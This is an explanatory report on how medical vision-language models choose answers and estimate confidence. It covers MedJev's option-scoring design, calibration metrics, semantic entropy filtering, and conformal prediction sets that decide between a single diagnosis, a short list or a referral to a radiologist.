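Some of these errors came from how the software turned probabilities into an answer. Qwen had to identify each MRI scan as one of four types, and it never chose FLAIR. Suppose it gave real FLAIR scans a probability of 0.35 for FLAIR and 0.50 for T2, another type, and gave real T2 scans 0.10 for FLAIR and 0.80 for T2. The FLAIR probability separates the two types, but Qwen would answer T2 for both because T2 always has the higher probability. Clef's probabilities separated the scan types about as well as Qwen's, but Clef chose the right type for 88.8% of scans, compared with Qwen's 61.5%. Erickson and Salehi suggest that a hospital could correct much of this bias by using its own cases to adjust the threshold for each option.

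### How MedJev works

*MedJev* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) presents a medical decision model built from Qwen3.5-4B, a small general-purpose VLM. Its input contains the images, the question and the options, with a special marker token after each option and a decision marker at the end. The model processes all of this in one forward pass, so the computation runs once instead of once per written token. Each token's vector draws on everything before it, so the vector at an option's marker combines the images, the question and the options up to that point, while the vector at the decision marker draws on the whole input.

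The decision head then scores how well each option matches. Language models already contain a mechanism for measuring how relevant one token is to another. It turns one token's vector into a "query" and the other's into a "key", and multiplies them. MedJev reuses this mechanism from Qwen's last layer, with the decision marker as the query and each option marker as a key. A small neural network adds a learned correction. For option $i$,

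$$s_i = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{a=1}^{H} \frac{q^{(a)} \cdot k_i^{(a)}}{\sqrt{d}} + c(h_d, h_i)$$

Here $q$ is the decision marker's query and $k_i$ is the option's key. The model has $H$ parallel copies of the mechanism, each using vectors of length $d$, and averages their results. The correction $c$ depends on the decision marker's vector $h_d$ and the option marker's vector $h_i$. It starts at zero, so training begins from the matching that Qwen had already learned. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

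$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

With scores of 2, 1 and 0 for pneumonia, atelectasis and hemorrhage, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the model chooses pneumonia.

Zhang and colleagues also removed eight of the 32 language layers, along with most of the last one, because these mainly generate text. They kept the whole vision encoder and every image token to avoid losing small lesions.

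The table compares MedJev with the original Qwen3.5-4B on four medical benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen | Accuracy, MedJev | Mean time, Qwen | Mean time, MedJev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 58.40% | 68.39% | 257 ms | 73 ms |
| PneumoniaMNIST (children's chest X-rays) | 92.79% | 94.23% | 267 ms | 65 ms |
| MedThinkVQA (cases with several images) | 36.39% | 51.94% | 1,843 ms | 251 ms |
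| PMC-VQA (figures from medical papers) | 56.95% | 61.68% | 373 ms | 65 ms |
| Average | 61.13% | 69.06% | 685 ms | 113 ms |

The gain on chest X-rays is small enough to be due to chance. On skin lesions, a model that always answered "melanocytic nevus" (an ordinary mole) would score about 60%. MedJev scores 8 points above that, and the original Qwen scores slightly below it.

### Training or format?

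Nearly all the gain in speed comes from the format, because removing the layers saved only about 16 of the 572 milliseconds. But Qwen's typical answer was faster than its average, which a few far longer replies raised. Its reasoning mode was off, and its median reply was only four to eight tokens long. On MedThinkVQA, its median time was 0.35 seconds, but about one request in a hundred took 28 seconds or more. MedJev's slowest requests took about 0.6 seconds.

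The gain in accuracy is harder to attribute. MedJev trained on 174,360 examples from the same four benchmarks, whereas the original Qwen had no such training. Zhang and colleagues tried several versions of MedJev, all with this training:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 32 layers, query-key score only | 68.31% |
| Reduced layers, query-key score only | 68.70% |
| Reduced layers, small network only | 68.83% |
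| Reduced layers, query-key score plus correction | 69.06% |

The choice of layers and scoring method explains less than 1 of the 7.9 points. The other 7.2 points are the gap between the original Qwen and the simplest trained version, which differs from it in both training and answer format. Fine-tuning Qwen on the same examples to write an option letter would have separated the effects of the two, but the researchers did not report such a test.

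Other evidence suggests that training matters more than the form of the answer. Zhang and colleagues tested two general-purpose decision models built on Qwen3.5-9B. On the three benchmarks with one image per question, both averaged about 66%, compared with 70.5% for Qwen3.5-9B when it wrote its answers, so removing the writing did not make the models more accurate. Mantha (2026), in *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions*, found something similar with text. Mantha trained small scoring parts on top of an unchanged Qwen3-8B, and the resulting model answered 46% of medical exam questions correctly, where guessing would score 25%. Mantha describes it as a fast baseline that needs little compute but is not competitive with much larger medical models.

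MedJev's restricted format prevents two kinds of failure that count as wrong answers. In one example, Qwen wrote 1,024 tokens without choosing an option. LLaVA-Med scored 0% on skin lesions because it put the option letter inside a sentence, which the scoring rules did not accept.

### When the right answer isn't on the list

MedJev needs someone to supply the answer options in advance. The benchmarks offered two to seven options, always including the right one. This format works well for questions such as "Does this X-ray show pneumonia?" and for choosing among the BI-RADS categories for breast imaging. For an open question such as "What could explain this opacity?", a doctor or another model would first have to write the differential diagnosis.

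If the list leaves out the patient's disease, the probabilities still add up to 1. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of −8, −9 and −10 give the same 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 as scores of 2, 1 and 0. A patient with a pulmonary embolism could therefore get a 67% probability of pneumonia from a model that scored all three options as poor matches. A hospital could add "none of these" or "indeterminate" to the list. But MedJev's developers kept only training examples whose reference answer matched one of the options, so training did little to teach the model when to reject them all.

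## Can a model's confidence be measured well enough to support a single answer?

A model's confidence can probably be measured well enough for narrow questions, if a hospital first checks the model against a few hundred of its own cases. No current measure is reliable enough for open questions about diagnosis. The confidence that models state in words often hardly differs between right and wrong answers, and better measures lose much of their accuracy on unfamiliar images.

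### Calibration error and the Brier score

To measure calibration, researchers group a model's answers by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $n$ is the total. In this invented example, a model has answered 100 questions:

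| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 80% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0.20 | 0.060 |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 0.15 | 0.075 |

The weighted gaps add up to an ECE of 0.155, so the model's confidence is 15.5 percentage points too high on average.

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ in each answer and the outcome $z_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

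$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i - z_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. A wrong answer adds 0.90 to the sum at 95% confidence but only 0.36 at 60%. The model in the table scores 0.227, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by stating 50% confidence every time.

### Calibrated but useless

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Model A assigns 70% confidence to every answer. Model B assigns 85% confidence to 80 answers, of which 68 are right, and 10% to the other 20, of which 2 are right.

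| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.79 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Both models are perfectly calibrated, but Model A's confidence can't help a doctor decide which answers to check. With Model B, the doctor could check the 20 low-confidence answers and catch 18 of the 30 errors.

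A real model's confidence figures can also have a low calibration error (ECE) without separating right answers from wrong ones well (measured by AUROC). *Just how sure are you?* (Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of getting a confidence figure from MedGemma-4B. One of them, SteerConf, combines the confidence the model states under several prompts. On the easiest of three sets of medical questions, SteerConf had an ECE of 0.050 and an AUROC of 0.69, while the paper's own training method had a worse ECE, 0.184, but a better AUROC, 0.93. SteerConf's ECE was low because its figures clustered around the model's average accuracy. On the two harder sets, where that average was lower, its ECE rose to 0.302 and 0.487.

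The AUROC matters more for deciding which answers to trust, because a bad ranking is harder for a hospital to correct than confidence that is consistently too high.

### Three sources of confidence

An estimate of a model's confidence can come from the probabilities it assigns to its tokens or answer options, from a number or phrase it writes when asked how confident it is, or from how often it repeats an answer when asked the same question again.

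In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested two measures of confidence, agreement between repeated answers and the model's stated confidence, in eight general-purpose VLMs with 2 to 38 billion parameters. When they asked each question 20 times and used the level of agreement as confidence, every model was overconfident, by 19 to 34 percentage points. Larger models did no better. Qwen3-VL-32B was right 65% of the time with an average confidence of 95%, and the 2-billion-parameter version had almost the same gap. Stated confidence was generally even less well calibrated, and none of the prompts they tested consistently fixed it, including those that asked the model to reason first.

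Agreement is not always better at separating right answers from wrong ones, though. These are the AUROC values for three of the models:

| Model | Closed questions: agreement | Closed questions: stated | Open questions: agreement | Open questions: stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

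Both measures are weak on closed questions, where a model that makes the same mistake 20 times looks certain.

Token probabilities are also too high on medical images, as Lotfinia and colleagues found with chest X-rays, but they can still be useful for ranking answers. Byun and colleagues improved the ranking by combining a model's confidence with a measure of how much its replies vary in meaning and whether they shift when the image changes slightly. This raised AUROC by an average of 0.053 across the eight models, with most of the gain on open questions. For closed questions, they replaced that measure with the gap between the model's internal scores for "yes" and "no", which raised Qwen3-VL-8B's AUROC by a further 0.150.

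*Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026) compared all three sources on whole reports from one model, MedGemma-4B. It used an automated score to measure how well each chest X-ray report matched the radiologist's, and checked how closely the model's confidence followed that score.

| Source of confidence | ECE | Correlation with report score |
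|---|---|---|
| Number the model states | 0.642 | 0.14 |
| Average token probability | 0.531 | 0.34 |
| Agreement between several reports | 0.436 | 0.33 |
| Probability of "true" when asked if the report is right | 0.399 | 0.17 |
| Small network trained on internal vectors | 0.121 | 0.37 |

The model's stated confidence is the easiest for a clinician to use, but it was the worst on both measures. The small network did best, but it needs labeled training cases and access to the model's internal vectors, which companies such as OpenAI don't give their customers.

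### Correcting overconfidence afterwards

If a model is predictably overconfident, a hospital can correct its confidence figures without changing the model. Platt scaling does this by fitting a smooth curve to cases with known answers. Byun and colleagues applied it to models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and cut the average expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence from 0.243 to 0.038 on closed questions and from 0.419 to 0.042 on open ones. These results look somewhat better than they should, because ECE groups answers by confidence and most of an overconfident model's answers fall into a few groups. When the researchers used groups of equal size, the error after correction was about 0.10 for both kinds of question.

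Platt scaling can't change how answers rank by confidence, so it doesn't change the AUROC. If a model assigns 95% confidence to a wrong diagnosis and 90% to a right one, Platt scaling might lower these to 65% and 58%, but the wrong diagnosis would still rank higher.

A correction may also work in one hospital and fail in another. *MVC-Bench* (Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) compared calibration methods on retinal photographs, tissue images and chest X-rays. It ranked the methods on one collection of images, then on others of the same type. Across 30 such comparisons, the average correlation between the rankings was −0.06, so a method's rank on one collection was little help in predicting its rank on another. The models tested were CLIP-type models, which write no text, but a hospital using a VLM would still be wise to test the correction on its own patients.

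### What training does to confidence

Preference training probably makes token probabilities less trustworthy, because it rewards replies that judges like, whether or not the probabilities stay accurate. The direct evidence comes from text models, in which Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), cited by Senoglu and colleagues, found such a deterioration. None of the medical studies described here compared a VLM before and after preference training.

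A related kind of training, reinforcement learning that rewards right answers, made the stated confidence of two small VLMs clearly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. In *Separating Capability from Confidence*, Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-2B and MedGemma-1.5-4B on questions from SLAKE, a radiology collection. Accuracy on new SLAKE questions rose by about 20 points for both models, to 64% and 68%, but the AUROC of their stated confidence fell from 0.58 to 0.54 for Qwen and from 0.62 to 0.51 for MedGemma. On six other medical collections, the AUROC fell from 0.70 and 0.59 to almost exactly chance (0.5). After training, both models stated near-maximum confidence for most answers, right or wrong.

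The models' internal vectors still held information about whether an answer was right. Xie and colleagues froze the models and trained small networks to predict correctness from those vectors. This method, DualRead, reached an AUROC of 0.95 for both models on SLAKE, while agreement between eight replies reached 0.83 for Qwen and 0.74 for MedGemma. On the six unfamiliar datasets, however, DualRead averaged only 0.67 for Qwen and 0.65 for MedGemma. On one of them, VQA-RAD, agreement did slightly better than DualRead for Qwen and slightly worse for MedGemma.

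Xie and colleagues also tested whether confidence depended on the image. They kept the question but swapped in a real image with a different correct answer, then looked at cases where the model was right on the original image and wrong on the new one. Confidence should fall in those cases. The models' stated confidence was about as likely to rise as to fall, whereas DualRead's confidence estimate was lower for the new image about 80% of the time on SLAKE.

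Medical fine-tuning has mixed effects on calibration. Byun and colleagues cite a study by Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) in which fine-tuning on radiology data made models more accurate but often less well calibrated. Sharifdeen and colleagues found that CLIP-type models with medical training were usually better calibrated than general-purpose ones, but MedCLIP was particularly poorly calibrated on chest X-rays. They suggest that the breadth of the medical data matters, since BioMedCLIP, which was better calibrated, was trained on a much larger and more varied collection.

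### Discrete semantic entropy

Counting repeated answers is difficult when a model can phrase one diagnosis in several ways. Discrete semantic entropy solves this by grouping the answers by meaning. The model answers the same question several times, with enough randomness for its answers to vary. A language model then compares each pair, and two answers go into the same group if each implies the other. "Pneumonia" and "lung infection consistent with pneumonia" would count as one answer. If a share $P_i$ of the answers falls into group $i$, the entropy is

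$$H = -\sum_i P_i \log P_i$$

Suppose a model answers ten times, with seven answers meaning pneumonia, two atelectasis and one hemorrhage. With natural logarithms, the entropy is

$$-(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.80 \text{ nats}$$

If all ten answers mean pneumonia, the entropy is 0. If all ten mean different things, it is 2.30.

Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, used this measure to decide which questions a model should answer. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 706 images, each with a question. Of these, 500 came from VQA-Med 2019, a public collection with equal numbers of questions about scan type, plane, organ and abnormality. The other 206 came from routine examinations, and the model had to give the diagnosis. Each model answered every question 15 times, and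 the researchers discarded questions with an entropy above a cutoff, either 0.6 or 0.3. With the base-10 logarithms they used, the 7-2-1 split has an entropy of about 0.35, so the stricter cutoff would narrowly exclude it.

| Model | Cutoff | Questions left unanswered | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 0% | 51.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.6 | 29% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.3 | 53% | 76.3% |
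| GPT-4.1 | None | 0% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.6 | 11% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.3 | 29% | 68.3% |

The paper prints 62.9% for GPT-4o at the looser cutoff and 63.8% for GPT-4.1 at the stricter one. Those figures conflict with the paper's reported gains and with its results for the two collections. The gains and the collection results both yield the values in the table.

Much of the improvement comes from dropping the hard kinds of question. At the stricter cutoff, GPT-4o answered 114 of the 125 questions about the type of scan but only 11 of the 125 about abnormalities. If its accuracy on each kind of question had stayed the same, this change in the mix would have raised its VQA-Med score from 59.0% to about 73%. The actual score was 79.0%, so selecting better answers within each kind of question accounts for only about a third of GPT-4o's gain, and less than a sixth of GPT-4.1's.

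Doctors seldom need a model to identify an image as an MRI scan. On abnormality questions, GPT-4.1 was right 12.8% of the time without the filter and 9.7% with the stricter cutoff. On the 206 diagnostic images, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 34% to 48%, but it answered only 29 of them. Both models are old, and a more accurate one would start from a higher baseline, but these results do not support giving a single diagnosis just because the entropy is low.

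Entropy measures consistency, so it can't detect an error that the model repeats every time. GPT-4o wrongly identified one image as a "Noncontrast MRI" with an entropy of 0. Qwen2.5-VL answered "no" for all 432 of Kale and Bajwa's X-rays with a collapsed lung, and nearly all of those answers would probably have passed the filter. Such errors are likely when a model has learned a misleading habit, because the habit affects every reply alike. Byun and colleagues found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.75 on open questions in the three models shown above, but only 0.53 to 0.61 on closed ones.

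The method is otherwise practical. It works with any model a hospital can query. Wienholt and colleagues estimate that it takes about six seconds per question if the requests run in parallel. It costs about $0.72 per question with GPT-4o, mostly for comparing the answers.

### Training a model to state honest confidence

Penalties for wrong answers, as discussed earlier, can teach a model when to abstain. A proper scoring rule goes further by giving the best average score to a model that states its true chance of being right. The Brier score is one such rule. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right and the model states $c$, its expected penalty is

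$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, and the squared term is zero only when $c = p$. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the expected penalty is 0.24 at a stated confidence of 60% and 0.40 at 100%.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues used the logarithmic rule, which is harsher on confident errors. With $s$ for the correctness of the report, from 0 to 1, the reward is proportional to

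$$s \log c + (1-s) \log(1-c)$$

Researchers trained MedGemma-4B on 3,000 chest X-ray studies to write a report followed by a confidence from 0 to 10. They applied the training only to the confidence number so that the reports would not change. A completely wrong report lost about 0.9 points at 60% confidence and 4.6 at 99%. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.642 to 0.106, and the correlation between confidence and report quality rose from 0.14 to 0.43. On X-rays from another collection, the ECE fell from 0.310 to 0.034.

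The fall in ECE doesn't by itself show that the model's confidence became informative. The reports' average score was only 0.25, so a model that always stated 25% would also have a very low ECE. The correlation is better evidence. In a small check with three raters and 50 reports, the correlation between the model's confidence and the raters' judgments rose from 0.07 to 0.27, which is still weak.

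The researchers also trained a version that gives a confidence for each sentence. Radiologists' reports supported 42% of all its sentences, 56% of those with a confidence of at least 8, and 64% of those with a confidence of 10. Only 53 of 6,317 sentences had a confidence of 10. About a third of even the model's most confident sentences were unsupported, so a radiologist would still have to check them.

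Senoglu and colleagues trained MedGemma-4B and Qwen2-VL-7B with the Brier score. They had each model answer every training question ten times under each of four conditions, which combined a real or black image with original or altered answer options. They trained the model's confidence to match its share of right answers, and to fall as much as accuracy did when the real image was replaced with a black one. Across three sets of questions, MedGemma's average expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.416 to 0.155 and its AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.69.

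Most of MedGemma's gain in AUROC came from the set it had trained on. On MedXpertQA, the hardest set, the models were right less than a quarter of the time, and no method gave either model an AUROC meaningfully above chance. Training usefully lowered MedGemma's confidence on such questions but did not enable it to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

Rewarding a model for both right answers and calibrated confidence can also involve a trade-off between the two. When Xie and colleagues trained Qwen with RLCR, which does this, its confidence reached an AUROC of 0.82 on SLAKE, compared with 0.54 after training for right answers alone. However, its accuracy was about 3 points lower, and its confidence still hardly changed when the images were swapped.

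### How conformal prediction builds a list

Conformal prediction avoids relying on the confidence figure itself. It uses cases with known diagnoses to work out how long a list must be to contain the truth at a chosen rate. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, describe the usual procedure for a model that gives each possible diagnosis a probability:

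1. Collect $n$ calibration cases that the model did not train on, each with a known diagnosis.
2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the true diagnosis. A high score means the model did badly on that case.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate $\alpha$, sort the scores from low to high, and take the one at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, as the threshold $\hat{q}$.
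4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis with a probability of at least $1-\hat{q}$.

Suppose a hospital has 99 calibration X-rays and accepts an error rate of 10%. The threshold is the 90th-lowest score, since (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.85, the list includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15.

| Diagnosis | Unclear X-ray | In the set? | Clear X-ray | In the set? |
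|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.40 | Yes | 0.90 | Yes |
| Atelectasis | 0.30 | Yes | 0.05 | No |
| Hemorrhage | 0.20 | Yes | 0.03 | No |
| Tumor | 0.10 | No | 0.02 | No |

The unclear X-ray gets three diagnoses and the clear one gets a single answer, so the length of the list reflects the model's uncertainty. If the hospital accepted only a 1% error rate, the threshold would be the highest of the 99 scores. If that score were 0.96, the unclear X-ray would get all four diagnoses and the clear one would get two. When the user demands more certainty, the method will "hedge its prediction by offering more options" (*Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, 2025).

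The method works even if the model is badly calibrated, because the threshold comes from the model's actual performance, but a poor model will produce long lists. The model also needs to give a probability to each possible diagnosis. An option-scoring model like MedJev can do this, but a chatbot writing free text doesn't do it directly.

### What the guarantee covers

For a set $C(X)$ and a true diagnosis $Y$, the guarantee is

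$$P(Y \in C(X)) \geq 1 - \alpha$$

The guarantee assumes that the calibration cases and new cases are exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come from the same mix of patients, scanners and diseases. A new scanner or a flu outbreak could break this assumption. The guarantee also can't cover a disease that is missing from the model's options.

The guarantee holds on average over patients, not for each one. If nine in ten patients are easy to diagnose and their lists contain the correct diagnosis 95% of the time, the overall rate would be 90% even if the remaining patients' lists contained it only 45% of the time. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification* (Octadion, Yudistira and Muflikhah, 2026) warns that a standard method that keeps lists short on average can hide severe failures on difficult medical images.

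It is also an average over possible sets of calibration cases. A hospital normally calibrates once and uses the same threshold for many patients, so an unlucky set of cases can affect all of them. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) tested this on images of colon tissue, with a target of 90%, in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*. With 10 calibration cases, 19% of the calibrations produced lists that contained the correct answer less than 85% of the time. With 200 cases, none did. *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, a study of skin lesions, used about 500 calibration cases.

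A list can include the true diagnosis as often as intended and still be a poor differential diagnosis. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared lists for images of cervical cells with labels from several experts. The lists reliably contained the true class but often included others that the experts considered unlikely.

The 90% guarantee covers all patients together, so lists with only one diagnosis may be right less often, and those are the lists a doctor would mainly act on. In Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* (2026), Jin, Moon and Zitnik address this with a method called StratCP. It first selects patients for whom a single answer is safe enough, limiting the expected share of errors among them to a level such as 5%. It then builds lists for everyone else, using only calibration cases that it would also not have selected for a single answer.

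One test of StratCP was to predict from tissue images whether a brain tumor had a particular mutation. With a 5% error limit, 9.6% of the positive calls that standard conformal prediction selected were wrong, compared with 4.6% for StratCP. The models in these tests classify images and do not write text, but the same approach should work for any VLM that scores a fixed set of options.

### Do people make better decisions with these lists?

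Cresswell and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 450 members of the public, who identified objects in photographs, emotions in online comments, or types of names in sentences. Participants received no help, the model's top three answers, or a conformal list. The researchers matched the two kinds of list to contain the correct answer about equally often. People with conformal lists were more accurate than those with three answers in all three tasks (59.1% versus 55.4% in the emotion task, for example), but they weren't consistently faster. The benefit was greatest when the list had only one answer, which suggests that conformal lists help partly by showing people when they don't need to consider alternatives.

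In two of the three tasks, however, the model's top answer alone was more accurate than people given either kind of list. The advantage over a fixed list may also depend on what else people see. Cresswell and colleagues did not show participants the model's probabilities or ranking. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024), an experiment with 600 people, found that people were less accurate with conformal lists than with a fixed number of top predictions on familiar kinds of images, but more accurate on unfamiliar ones, where the probabilities attached to the top predictions were less reliable. Probabilities therefore seem to help when they are accurate, and a bare list omits them.

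The closest evidence for medicine is *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation* (Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025), in which 62 cardiologists interpreted recordings of the heart's electrical activity with advice that named either one diagnosis or a set of possible ones. Their diagnoses were significantly more accurate with the set, particularly in complex cases and among cardiologists with less than 10 years of experience. The researchers simulated the AI, so the study shows how doctors respond to good lists but doesn't test whether a real model can produce them.

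Even a perfect list leaves the doctor to choose among the diagnoses. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the best way to use a conformal set is "underdefined", because the guarantee doesn't show how likely each item is. Ranking the diagnoses and adding corrected probabilities would help, provided the hospital has tested those probabilities too.

### One answer, a short list or a referral

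These results suggest a rule for deciding what a model should show. Before using it, the hospital would test the model on at least 200 of its own cases for each kind of question, and preferably more. It would then choose an acceptable error rate, and apply the rule to each new patient:

| Result for this patient | What the model shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The set has one diagnosis, and local tests show an acceptable error rate among such answers | One answer | "Pneumonia, about 90%." |
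| The set has two or three diagnoses | A ranked list with probabilities and a next step | "Pneumonia 40%, atelectasis 30%, hemorrhage 20%. A CT scan could help tell them apart." |
| The set is longer, the image is unlike the calibration cases, or the hospital has not tested this kind of question | Referral to a human | "A radiologist needs to read this X-ray." |

For a yes/no question, a set that contains both "yes" and "no" means the model can't determine the answer, so it should refer the patient in this case too. The limit of three diagnoses is a judgment, and a specialist might find five useful. The model should also mention a dangerous disease whenever its probability is above the treatment threshold, even if the disease isn't in the set.

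No trial appears to have tested this rule with a VLM. Its usefulness would depend on how many patients ended up in each row. With the stricter entropy cutoff, GPT-4o left 177 of the 206 diagnostic images (86%) in Wienholt and colleagues' study unanswered. A tool that sent that share of cases to a radiologist would save little work, especially if half of its remaining answers were wrong.
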